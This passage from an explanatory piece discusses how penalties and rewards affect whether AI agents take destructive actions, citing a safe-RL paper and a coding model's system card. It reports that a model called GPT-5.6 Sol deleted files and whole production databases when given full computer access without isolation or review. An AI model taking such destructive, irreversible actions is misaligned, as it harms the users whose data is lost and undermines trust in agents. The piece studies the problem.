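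Very large penalties can also stop an agent from doing its task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in simulated movement tasks to find the largest that kept at least 75% of the original return. In one navigation task, even a weight of 0.3 reduced the return below that level.

It is hard to find a published experiment that trains the same software agent with penalties of different sizes for a destructive action, such as deleting files, and counts how often each version takes that action. The nearest example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a reward for avoiding damage. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the coding model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them. It scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, compared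 with 0.76 for the previous model. The two models also differed in other ways, and OpenAI's description of the training doesn't give the size of the reward.

Destructive actions can also depend on how people run an agent. In July 2026, developers reported that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted files and whole production databases. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, the deletions almost always happened when the model had full access to a computer, without an isolated workspace or automatic review, and accidentally cleared the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. However, a comparison of two models can't isolate the effect of a penalty.
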